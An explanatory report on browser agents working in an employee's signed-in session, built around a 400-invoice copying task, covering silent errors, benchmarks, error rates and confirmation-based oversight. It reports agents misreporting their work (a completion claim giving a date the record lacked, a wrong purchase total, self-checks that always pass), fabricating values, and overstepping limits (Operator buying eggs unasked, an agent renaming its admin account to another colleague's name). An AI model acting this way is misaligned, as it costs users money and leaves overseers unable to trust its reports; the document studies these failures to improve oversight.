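# Browser agents that act with a user's own login: undetected errors and the oversight that can catch them

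## How a browser agent works inside a signed-in session

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly reading web pages and clicking and typing in them. It uses the same screens as a person, so it can operate almost any web application, including old ones that other software can't connect to. Companies use these agents for routine office work, such as filling in forms, updating customer records and collecting documents from suppliers' websites. Most of this work requires logging in, so the agent often works in a signed-in session, where the website treats every request from the browser as coming from the logged-in user. The agent then has inherited permissions, meaning the full rights of that user's account.

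The arrangement is convenient, but it makes some mistakes hard to see. If the agent enters a wrong but plausible figure, the application stores it under the employee's name without an error message. This is a silent error, a wrong result that triggers no warning and looks like a task completed normally.

Suppose an employee in an accounts department has to copy 400 invoices from a supplier portal, a website where suppliers file their bills, into the company's accounting system. The accounting system is the system of record, meaning the company treats its data as authoritative. Each invoice has six fields to copy (supplier, invoice number, invoice date, due date, net amount and tax), or 2,400 values in total. The employee, already signed in to both sites, asks an agent to copy everything and turns to other work. Three weeks later, the department has to settle its figures for the month.

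Vendors advertise browser agents for very similar work. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes agents in Google's Chrome browser that log in to several billing platforms, then retrieve and reconcile the PDF invoices. 9to5Mac's *Claude’s Chrome side panel is now a full Cowork session* reports a similar example from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which Claude collects invoice details from several vendor portals and puts them in a spreadsheet.

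### The loop

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, describes how a browser agent works. A developer's program sends the model an instruction and a list of possible actions, such as opening an address, reading the page, clicking, typing or taking a screenshot. The model replies with one or more of these actions, and the program carries them out in a real browser and sends back the results. This repeats until the model answers in plain text. A run is one attempt at a task, from instruction to final message.

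The program can send the page to the model as a screenshot, and the model then gives the pixel coordinates of the spot to click. It can also send an accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, links and boxes that browsers produce for screen-reading software. The program tags each item in the tree with a short reference, such as "ref_4", which the model can use to click it. Anthropic recommends the tree where a page has a usable one, because a reference still works after a layout shift that would make a coordinate point to the wrong thing. But some content doesn't appear in the tree, and the model has to use the screenshot instead. Anthropic's examples include long lists that load only the visible rows, which are common in business software.

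For one invoice, the model might read the portal page, switch to the tab with the accounting system, click the amount box, type 1,284.50, fill the other five boxes, press Save and take a screenshot. It can request several of these actions in one turn, and the program runs them in sequence until one fails. An action fails only when the program can't carry it out, for example because the element to be clicked no longer exists. Typing the wrong amount counts as a success, and so does typing the right amount into the wrong box, since the typing action enters text wherever the cursor is. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to a version of the loop that controls a whole desktop, "OK" alone is a sufficient result for most actions.

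Nothing in the loop itself compares the saved entry with the invoice. The model can make that comparison if it looks at the page again, but Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results". Anthropic suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step worked. This helps only when the model reads the screenshot correctly, and for 2,400 values it adds many images to process.

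In Anthropic's sample program, the loop stops when the model's reply contains no further action or when the program reaches a preset limit on rounds. The programmer's comment beside the first of these exits reads "No more tool use; task complete", meaning that the program counts the task as complete because the model has stopped requesting actions. The model's closing message is its completion claim, the agent's own statement that the task is done. The sample program doesn't separately test that claim, but developers can add a test.

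### What the website receives

Browsers and servers communicate through separate requests, and the basic web protocol does not link one request to the next. Logging in creates that link. The user proves their identity once, with a password and perhaps a code from a phone, and the server sends the browser a session cookie, a small piece of text that typically holds a long random string. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the server uses the string to find the user's account and apply its permissions. Some applications instead use a token, a string that can itself contain the user's identity and the login's expiry time, and that the server has often signed cryptographically. The server normally treats whoever holds the cookie or token as the user.

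Claude in Chrome is an extension that operates the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions it needs, including Chrome's "debugger" permission, which lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots. A click made this way triggers the same code in the page as a mouse click. The page sends the same request, and Chrome attaches the same cookie. The accounting system receives a valid form from the employee's browser and network address, and records that the employee entered the invoice.

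A website can look for signs of an agent, such as typing that is too fast or too regular, and a company that runs agents on its own servers can add a signature to their requests so that sites recognise them. But these methods detect automation in general, and an ordinary accounting system has no reason to record such a suspicion beside an invoice. There is better evidence on the agent's side. A trace, the record of a run with its actions, screenshots and the agent's stated reasons, can show which entries the agent made. Chrome also keeps a partial record. Berschadski explains that it tags background pages the agent visited as agent actions in the browsing history. None of this evidence appears in the ledger, so someone who opens it three weeks later has to know to look elsewhere.

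An agent has the same rights in a signed-in session whether or not the model has seen the password. Anthropic offers one way to hide it, a sign-in through the password manager 1Password. The user approves each request with biometrics, and 1Password fills in the credential without exposing it to Claude.

### Where the session lives

An agent in the user's own browser needs the least preparation, because the logins are already there. 9to5Mac contrasts Claude in Chrome, which uses those logins, with the browser inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses a profile isolated from them. Claude in Chrome can run tasks on a schedule and continue while the user works in another tab, so the user doesn't have to watch. TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* reports that the extension submitted passwords without supervision, and adds that a user might not even know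 about a login.

Berschadski presents inherited permissions as a safeguard because an agent can't export data that its user has no right to export. This limits the agent to what the employee can do, which may be more than the task requires. An agent that only needs to copy invoices can also approve payments if the employee can. Administrators can restrict Claude in Chrome to a list of approved websites. Such a list can keep the agent out of the payroll site, but it can't let the agent enter invoices and stop it from deleting them when both happen in the same application.

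The browser can also run on a remote machine operated by the agent's vendor or the employer. The employee opens a view of that browser, signs in and hands control back to the agent. The cookie is now stored on the remote machine, and websites receive that machine's network address, so a site that checks for unfamiliar addresses may detect the change. The agent still has all the rights of the employee's account, and its entries still carry the employee's name. The login may also remain active after the job ends. Playwright, a browser automation tool that AI agents can operate, preserves cookies and login state between sessions by default.

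An agent can have its own account, such as a user called "invoice-agent" that the administrator allows only to draft invoices. Its entries then carry that name. When a task requires a login, Anthropic advises developers to use a dedicated account with few privileges and to keep human confirmation for actions that change the account. The company's own Chrome extension, however, works through the employee's existing logins, probably because that session is already open, whereas a separate account requires an administrator, perhaps another licence, and a decision about what the agent may do.

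### From office scripts to agents

Offices automated this kind of copying long before language models. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts that repeat fixed steps on a screen, such as opening a page, reading a field and pasting its value elsewhere. A script has no general understanding of the page, so it often stops when a supplier redesigns its portal. A browser agent can usually find the field under its new label and continue. This is the main attraction of agents over scripts, but it is also a new source of risk, because an agent may continue on a wrong guess where a script would have stopped and someone would have checked.

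In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which let Claude operate a desktop from screenshots. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a remote browser, which the user could take over to sign in. Later that year, Perplexity and OpenAI released browsers with built-in agents, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, and Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension. The robotic process automation (RPA) industry also adopted these models. By December 2025, UiPath, one of its largest firms, had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

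Companies can now choose from a wide range of browser agents. Anthropic sells Claude in Chrome on its Team and Enterprise plans, together with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose desktop version is gaining a built-in browser. Google offers companies "auto browse" in Chrome. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rolling out to Business and Enterprise customers and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. TechRadar lists filling in forms and updating customer records among OpenAI's own examples, and notes that businesses won't necessarily need custom connections between their systems. OpenAI tells companies they can start "without extensive preparation or engineering work". For the accounts employee, this means no one has to build a link between the portal and the accounting system. But the checks such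 a link might have included, such as those on totals or duplicate numbers, exist only if the accounting system already has them or someone adds them.

### What current agents can do

The usual benchmark is OSWorld, a set of tasks on a Linux desktop that a program scores by checking the result. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the corrected version now in use. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent on it, compared with a human reference of 72.4. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table from August 2026, lists another system at 90.2. OpenAI's entry from July 2025 in the same table is 31.3, so scores rose this far in about a year.

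However, these tasks are short, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interprets a near-perfect score as the ability to carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses longer tasks, with an average of 9.2 interdependent subgoals, on which Claude Opus 5's score drops from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent. The model also sometimes finished every subgoal and then continued with irrelevant actions, occasionally for more than 50 steps. These extra actions waste time on a test machine, but they could do damage in a live accounting system where the agent has an employee's full rights.

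*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One resembles the invoice job: the agent files an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal, picks the correct amount out of messy receipts, traces the order through email and a bank account, and has to ask the user about an inconsistency. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the workflows in full and scored 54.8 per cent with partial credit for the checkpoints it passed. The agents failed because they lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped verification, not because they had trouble clicking or typing. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

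Newer models do much better. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had 77.9 per cent partial credit on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* and had fully completed 41.7 per cent of tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, a page from the aggregator AnotherWrapper. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3 per cent partial credit for the new model on a subset of the updated OSWorld 2.1, compared with 81.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The same page describes Fable 5.2 as verifying its own work. Yet the model scores 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9.

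Partial credit is too generous a measure for bookkeeping. If each field were a checkpoint of equal weight, an invoice with five of its six fields correct would score 83 per cent, but the entry would still be wrong. Neither of the two main tests closely matches the invoice job. Each invoice is about as simple as an OSWorld-Verified task, but the job has 400 of them in a row, and OSWorld 2.0 deliberately excludes tasks whose difficulty comes from repetition. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence of how many of the 2,400 values will be right.

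## How a wrong entry stays hidden until a deadline

The benchmarks don't show how many of the 2,400 values will be wrong, but the kinds of error an agent can make are easy to list. An accounting form can accept a false entry because it usually checks only that the amount is a number, the date exists, the supplier is on the company's list and no required box is empty.

*RITE* (2026), which tests how shopping systems built on AI agents handle wrong data from their tools, sorts such silent errors into two groups. Some point to the wrong object, such as a different supplier. Others keep the right object but change one of its details, for instance by moving a number into a neighbouring range or reusing an outdated value. Seven errors matter most in the invoice job.

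| Error | Example | Why the form accepts it | Who probably notices first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | The agent types 1,234.50 instead of 1,284.50 | It is a valid amount | The supplier, when the payment is 50.00 short |
| Wrong supplier | The agent picks the first of two similar names | Both suppliers are on the list | The supplier who doesn't get paid |
| Wrong period | The agent reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April | Both dates exist and both months are open | The accountant who compares the month's costs with the budget |
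| Duplicate | The page is slow, so the agent enters the invoice again | The second entry is as complete as the first | The person who approves payments, or the supplier who receives the money twice |
| Skipped row | The agent enters 399 of the 400 invoices | Nobody submits a form for the missing invoice, so no check runs | The supplier, after the due date |
| Unsaved edit | The agent corrects an amount and leaves the page without saving | The old amount stays, and it was valid too | The supplier or the accountant |
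| Invented value | The invoice shows no due date, so the agent enters one 30 days ahead | The box only requires a date | Perhaps nobody, or a supplier with shorter payment terms |

Everything in the last column happens after the run. Suppliers usually complain only once a due date has passed. The accountant compares costs with the budget at the month-end close, three weeks after the run. A skipped invoice with 60 days to pay can go unnoticed even past the close, which leaves the month's reported costs too low. The employee can't help much by then, because they never looked at the invoices.

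### What stricter checks catch and miss

Many accounting systems have additional checks that may reject a second invoice with the same number from the same supplier, or a date in a month that the department has already closed. These checks stop the simplest duplicates and some wrong dates. But a duplicate check typically compares text, so if the agent types INV-0457 the first time and 0457 the second, the system may treat them as two invoices. A misread digit in the invoice number has the same effect.

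A required field can even lead the agent to invent a value. If an invoice shows no due date, the form rejects an empty field but accepts a guess, so to complete the entry the agent has to guess or stop and ask.

People make similar mistakes. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026, and 71 of them were ordinary errors in formulas, data entry or data handling. One wrong date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million. In California, a row shifted in the file used to distribute state education money, and Sutter County received about $105 million instead of $25 million. The county noticed and returned the money. A less careful recipient might have kept quiet, so overpayments can stay hidden longer than underpayments. The 121 failures were severe cases that reached the press, so we can't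 use them to estimate how common such errors are.

Entries under the wrong supplier or customer are hard to find because the totals can still be right. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave browser agents logins to real business applications and compared the saved records with the correct ones. In one task, the agent had to add a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting program. Claude Opus 4.6 also filled in a contact person's name, so the program created a private individual, Elena Vasquez, and stored the company name as a detail of her record. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that record. The balance report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. A search for the company as a customer would have found nothing. Six of the nine models tested on this task failed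 to add the company as a customer.

A web form can hold typed text in the browser until someone saves it, so a screenshot may show the new value while the server still has the old one. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) tested agents in Odoo, a widely used business system, and found that those working from screenshots sometimes commit half-edited orders. These agents can't reliably tell whether a cell, date picker or autocomplete box has accepted the intended value.

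Shi and colleagues describe a similar failure. Opus 4.6 created a bill with the date 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the mistake and clicked the edit button, but never checked whether the correction had worked. Forty-one steps later, it had paid the bill and ticked it off its list, and its completion claim gave the date as 20 March even though the record still had 19 March.

Most failed checks in the same benchmark involved missing records rather than wrong values. This suggests that an accounts department should worry about skipped rows at least as much as misread digits, although the tasks were longer and more varied than copying invoices, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Counting the entries will reveal a skipped row unless the agent also entered another invoice twice, which would bring the count back to the expected 400.

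### How many errors to expect

If each field has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a batch of *n* fields contains *n* × *p* wrong values on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 2,400 fields and an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the average is 2,400 × 0.002 = 4.8 wrong values, and the chance of a batch with no errors is 0.998^2,400, or about 0.8 per cent.

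The 0.2 per cent is only an illustration, since an agent's real error rate depends on the model, the portal and the quality of the invoices. Measured human error rates give some idea of whether the figure is reasonable. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. They compared single entry, where one person types the data, with double entry, where two people type it independently and someone resolves the differences. They also included optical scanning and abstracting data from medical records. The table applies their average rates to a batch of 2,400 fields.

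| Method | Wrong fields | Expected errors in 2,400 fields | Chance of a flawless batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 0.14% | 3.4 | 3.5% |
| Assumed rate for the agent | 0.20% | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 7.0 | 0.1% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 17.8 | below 0.001% |
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 158 | below 0.001% |

Error rates varied widely around these averages, with single entry ranging from 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields. *Quality control of phenotypic forms data*, which covers a diabetes study with certified data-entry staff, reports an overall rate of 0.1 per cent. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry*, which covers a large tobacco survey in India, reports an average of 0.5 per cent for household records and 0.7 per cent for individual ones. Copying a clearly labelled invoice is probably closest to single entry, but the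 task becomes more like abstraction when the agent has to work out which of three dates on a page is the invoice date.

The assumed error rate is therefore not harsh, since an agent that achieved it would be somewhat more accurate than the average for single entry by a person. Even so, the agent would almost never complete a batch without an error. To have an even chance of no errors in 2,400 fields, it would need an error rate of about one wrong value in 3,500.

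The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that misreads one supplier's date format may misread the date on every invoice from that supplier. In the Indian survey, the share of wrong fields in household records ranged from 0 per cent in some districts to 8 per cent in others, so human errors cluster too.

Errors can be clustered in a few batches without changing the average. In an extreme case, each batch either has no errors or has both dates wrong on all 40 invoices from one supplier, which makes 80 wrong values. An average of 4.8 errors per batch then means that 94 batches in 100 have no errors and six have 80 each.

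Scattered errors are harder to find by spot checks, so the scattered errors that the simple formula describes are the most likely to remain until the close. If someone checks 20 of the 400 invoices at random and recognises every error in them, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 bad invoices. With only five bad invoices scattered through the batch, the chance is about 23 per cent.

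### Why the agent rarely corrects the error

An agent could catch many of these errors itself by looking at both sites again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share a task. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, followed it to the final output and looked for anything in the trace that contradicted it.

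Errors entered early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through a run. In the invoice job, that would be around invoice 72 of 400. In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88 per cent of those 68 runs. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

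In 31 per cent of runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated the error. For the invoice job, restarting could also create duplicates, because the accounting system keeps whatever the agent has already saved.

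The most common origin, at 42 per cent, was a wrong decision despite adequate information. Another 26 per cent were fabrications, where an agent asserted something it had never observed. Some agents passed a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that then reported success. An invented due date could go unnoticed in the same way in a form that accepts any date. Only 11 per cent were misread or dropped observations, though these would probably be more common in copying figures than in the question answering and programming in these runs.

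Wang and colleagues also describe a run that is not among the 95, from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company for testing agents. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. It was signed in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited.

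For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied no code and the account still had the wrong name. Two of the agent's observations had shown what was wrong. An ordinary user account might not have allowed the renaming, but the agent had inherited an administrator's permissions. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's name.

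A separate instance of Claude annotated the 95 runs using a written protocol, and the researchers report no check of its agreement with human annotators. People had earlier marked the step with the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark in 59 per cent of them. Some difference is reasonable, because an early false belief may cause the decisive mistake later, but the percentages are approximate.

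The sample also contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often successful runs include evidence that looks just as worrying. An alarm that caught the 72 per cent might therefore also raise many false alarms.

### Who finally notices

If neither the form nor the agent flags the error, it remains until a person notices it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily digests, and sends the results to its owner by chat. During each failure, all the automatic indicators showed that everything was fine for a period, which ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

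The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are small programs that each check a piece of code, and 827 further checks of its rules and settings. They missed nearly all the incidents. About 70 per cent were discovered when a person read the output as a user and noticed something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or hadn't arrived.

Wu groups the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

- In one incident, software behaved differently on the live machine than in development.
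- In four, the code relied on a wrong assumption about its surroundings.
- In five, some layer of software swallowed an error or removed the information about its cause.
- In four, the system turned bad data into plausible false output.
- In eight, someone had missed a step in setting up or running the system, or a diagnostic tool had itself failed.

In one incident, a malformed character broke a request, and the resulting error messages ended up among the notes a model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a normal digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

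In another incident, closer to the invoice job, a program assigned each line of a model's answer to a field by its position. When the model left out a line, every later value moved into the wrong field. An agent that keeps its notes in a similar list could shift a whole column of amounts by one invoice, and every amount would still be a real one from the portal.

In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked a backup. It had also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added later would block 13 from recurring.

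The evidence comes from one system, and the people who ran it also classified its failures, with help from Claude. The 70 per cent figure is an estimate. The collection leaves out every error that a test caught in time, so it makes the tests look less effective than they were.

The finding about human readers only partly applies to accounting. Readers can notice a strange digest, but 1,234.50 entered in place of 1,284.50 looks normal in a ledger. The supplier is often best placed to catch the error because they know how much to expect, but they see nothing until the payment arrives.

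### When one month's errors enter the next

An error left in one month's books can affect the next month's, because each month's opening balances are the previous month's closing balances. Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested this in July 2025 with AccountingBench, in which models had to close the books of a real business. The test used one year of the company's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The models' balances were within 1 per cent of an accountant's after the first month, but later they were more than 15 per cent off.

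The models of July 2025 are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how accurate an agent would be today. The pattern is still useful for planning a trial, because a department that tested those models for one month would have seen their best result and had little reason to expect the later errors.

Accounting is also difficult for newer models. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* covers 160 tasks in 10 simulated companies. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4 per cent of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt, and Mercor emphasises that models rarely succeed consistently. A criterion may cover much more than copying a value, so the other 43.6 per cent is not a data-entry error rate.

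### What newer models still get wrong

Models still make errors when they read from images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants, and a model passed a set only if it answered each variant correctly four times. The same five models passed an average of 85.8 per cent of the sets. The 400 invoices are also close variants of one another, and the agent has to get all of them right.

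Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Reading text in images was one of the models' least accurate skills, though it was one of the easiest for people. In 40 per cent of the failed cases, the answer was a near miss, off by one or with a single wrong element. In bookkeeping, a near miss can be worse than a large error, because a wrong amount of 1,234.50 attracts less attention than one of 12,345,000.

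More reasoning didn't help much with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Telling a model to think carefully about a screenshot may therefore do little if it can't read a digit properly. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Running the job twice and comparing the results would miss such errors if the model made the same mistake both times.

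These figures overstate the risk for a typical invoice because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and some of the text was handwritten or distorted. A model also classified the causes of the wrong answers, although a second model agreed with it in 84 per cent of cases. An agent that reads a portal through the accessibility tree receives the digits as text and doesn't have to recognise them, so the danger is greatest with scanned or photographed invoices.

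Agents show a different weakness when a task requires interpretation. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called MBABench-2.0, which asks agents to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The best agent passed 16 per cent of the tasks when judged on both accuracy and professional quality. On accuracy alone, the top score was 59 per cent for tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

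Of the attempts with wrong figures, 44 per cent failed because the agent misread the instructions and 28 per cent because it lacked professional judgement. One agent paid a full monthly salary twice a month. On another task, seven agents were asked for the movement during the period, which was 26.4 million, but reported a balance of 933.6 million, a real figure from the accounts. The equivalent in the invoice job would be to enter the total including tax in the box for the net amount.

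Stronger agents made far fewer technical errors. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85 per cent of inaccurate attempts, compared with 52 per cent among the other agents. Building a financial model takes much more interpretation than copying six fields, so these shares won't carry over directly. But they suggest that as agents improve, fewer of their errors will be broken formulas or empty cells, which a person can spot at a glance.

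The agents also added checks to their spreadsheets, but many were of little use. Poeltl and colleagues found that the checks mostly compared the agent's figures with others in the same workbook. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In dozens of workbooks, the overall status could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had broken.

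An invoice agent could make the same mistake by adding up the amounts it entered and comparing the sum with the total in the accounting system. The two would agree even if the agent had misread ten invoices. To find those errors, someone has to compare the entries with the supplier's own records, a check accountants call reconciliation.

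## The case for asking a person before important steps

Reconciliation finds a wrong entry only after the agent has saved it. Many developers involve a person earlier by having the agent prepare an important step, such as a payment, and wait for the user to approve it.

Supporters of asking first argue that the user knows what the task is for, including things that no web page contains, such as which of two similarly named suppliers the company buys from. The user is also responsible for the entries, which are made in their name. If the user sees a payment before it goes out, they can stop it, but afterwards they may have to ask the recipient for the money back.

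In *Magentic-UI*, which presents an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue that people can get useful work out of imperfect agents by correcting them along the way. They expect human involvement to remain essential even when agents become more reliable, because tasks will still contain unforeseen ambiguities. But every interruption takes up the user's time, and the researchers see people's limited ability to oversee many agents at once as the main constraint.

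### Four ways to involve the user

A user can approve a plan before the run starts. Magentic-UI first asks about anything unclear in the request, then shows a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts them. If the plan fails later, the system writes a new one and asks for approval again. In the invoice job, the user can explain at this point that a supplier puts the day before the month in dates, or that the agent should set aside any invoice without a due date. Such an instruction takes a minute to give and could save hours of corrections. But the plan contains no invoice values yet, so the user can't catch a misread digit at this stage.

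With a confirmation prompt, the agent asks the user to approve one action before taking it. OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask before actions such as buying something, sending an email or deleting calendar events. In one example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's tests and safeguards, Operator has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some riskier tasks altogether, such as banking transactions, and it did so in 94 per cent of test cases.

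Operator itself had to identify which steps needed the user's approval. Magentic-UI adds a check outside the agent. The developer sorts possible actions into three groups: those that always require approval, such as uploading a file; those that never do, such as scrolling; and those that may, such as clicking a button. A click can open a menu or send a payment, so a separate model examines the proposed click and decides whether the user must approve it. Clicking Save in an accounting system would fall into the third group.

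On some sensitive websites, such as email services, Operator also required the user to watch, and this "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This ensures that someone has the page open, but not that they are reading it. It also removes much of the convenience, since the accounts employee couldn't do other work while the agent copied 400 invoices.

Finally, the user can take over the browser. OpenAI designed Operator to request this when a site needs a password or payment details, and to take no screenshots while the user types them. In Magentic-UI, the user can step in at any time, correct a form by hand and let the agent continue. The agent can also request help, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It may ask about unclear tasks, but it is instructed to do its best before asking for help. This keeps interruptions rare,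 though in bookkeeping it could encourage the agent to guess a missing due date that the employee could easily have supplied.

Taking over or refusing approval helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that selects museum tickets for the wrong day. The user can refuse to approve the payment, but first has to notice that the date is wrong.

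### How often agents ask when they should

A confirmation prompt is also useless if the agent doesn't show it. In a column that the NZ Herald also published, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery sites, which also gave it access to the credit cards stored there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a credit card alert appeared on Fowler's phone.

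Fowler had asked Operator only for a search, but it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, a figure that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* also gives. Operator wrongly reported the total as $19.68. A confirmation prompt would have given Fowler the chance to stop the order.

OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was "actively examining why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The case shows a weakness in letting the agent decide when to ask for confirmation, because a model that misunderstands the task may also fail to recognize that it should ask.

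OpenAI had published test results on such failures a month earlier. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that required it, and so missed about one in 12.

In a separate test, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. That seems optimistic for the reminder, because the confirmation would have to show the date and the user would have to notice the error.

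Newer models ask for confirmation more reliably. Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists confirmation scores of 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 in general. The tests may differ from Operator's, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If saving an invoice counted as a general case and the agent failed to ask 6 per cent of the time, it would save 24 of the 400 invoices without asking. These misses might also cluster, because an agent that treats one invoice as too routine to ask about will probably treat the next one the same way.

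OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often something went wrong rather than how often the agent asked. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes likely, though every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The table gives the share of unwanted outcomes.

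| Model | Measure | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | All unwanted outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and a small one to Astra, which already caused far fewer problems without it. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. A bigger limitation for bookkeeping is that the categories cover acts such as leaking data, deleting things or contacting outsiders without permission, but none covers entering a wrong amount in a form the agent was allowed to fill in.

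Agents can also ask too often. OpenAI warns developers that Astra is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. If the employee is in a meeting, an unnecessary question after invoice 12 delays the other 388.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

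Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the required oversight measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't generally require systems to ask a person before each action. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

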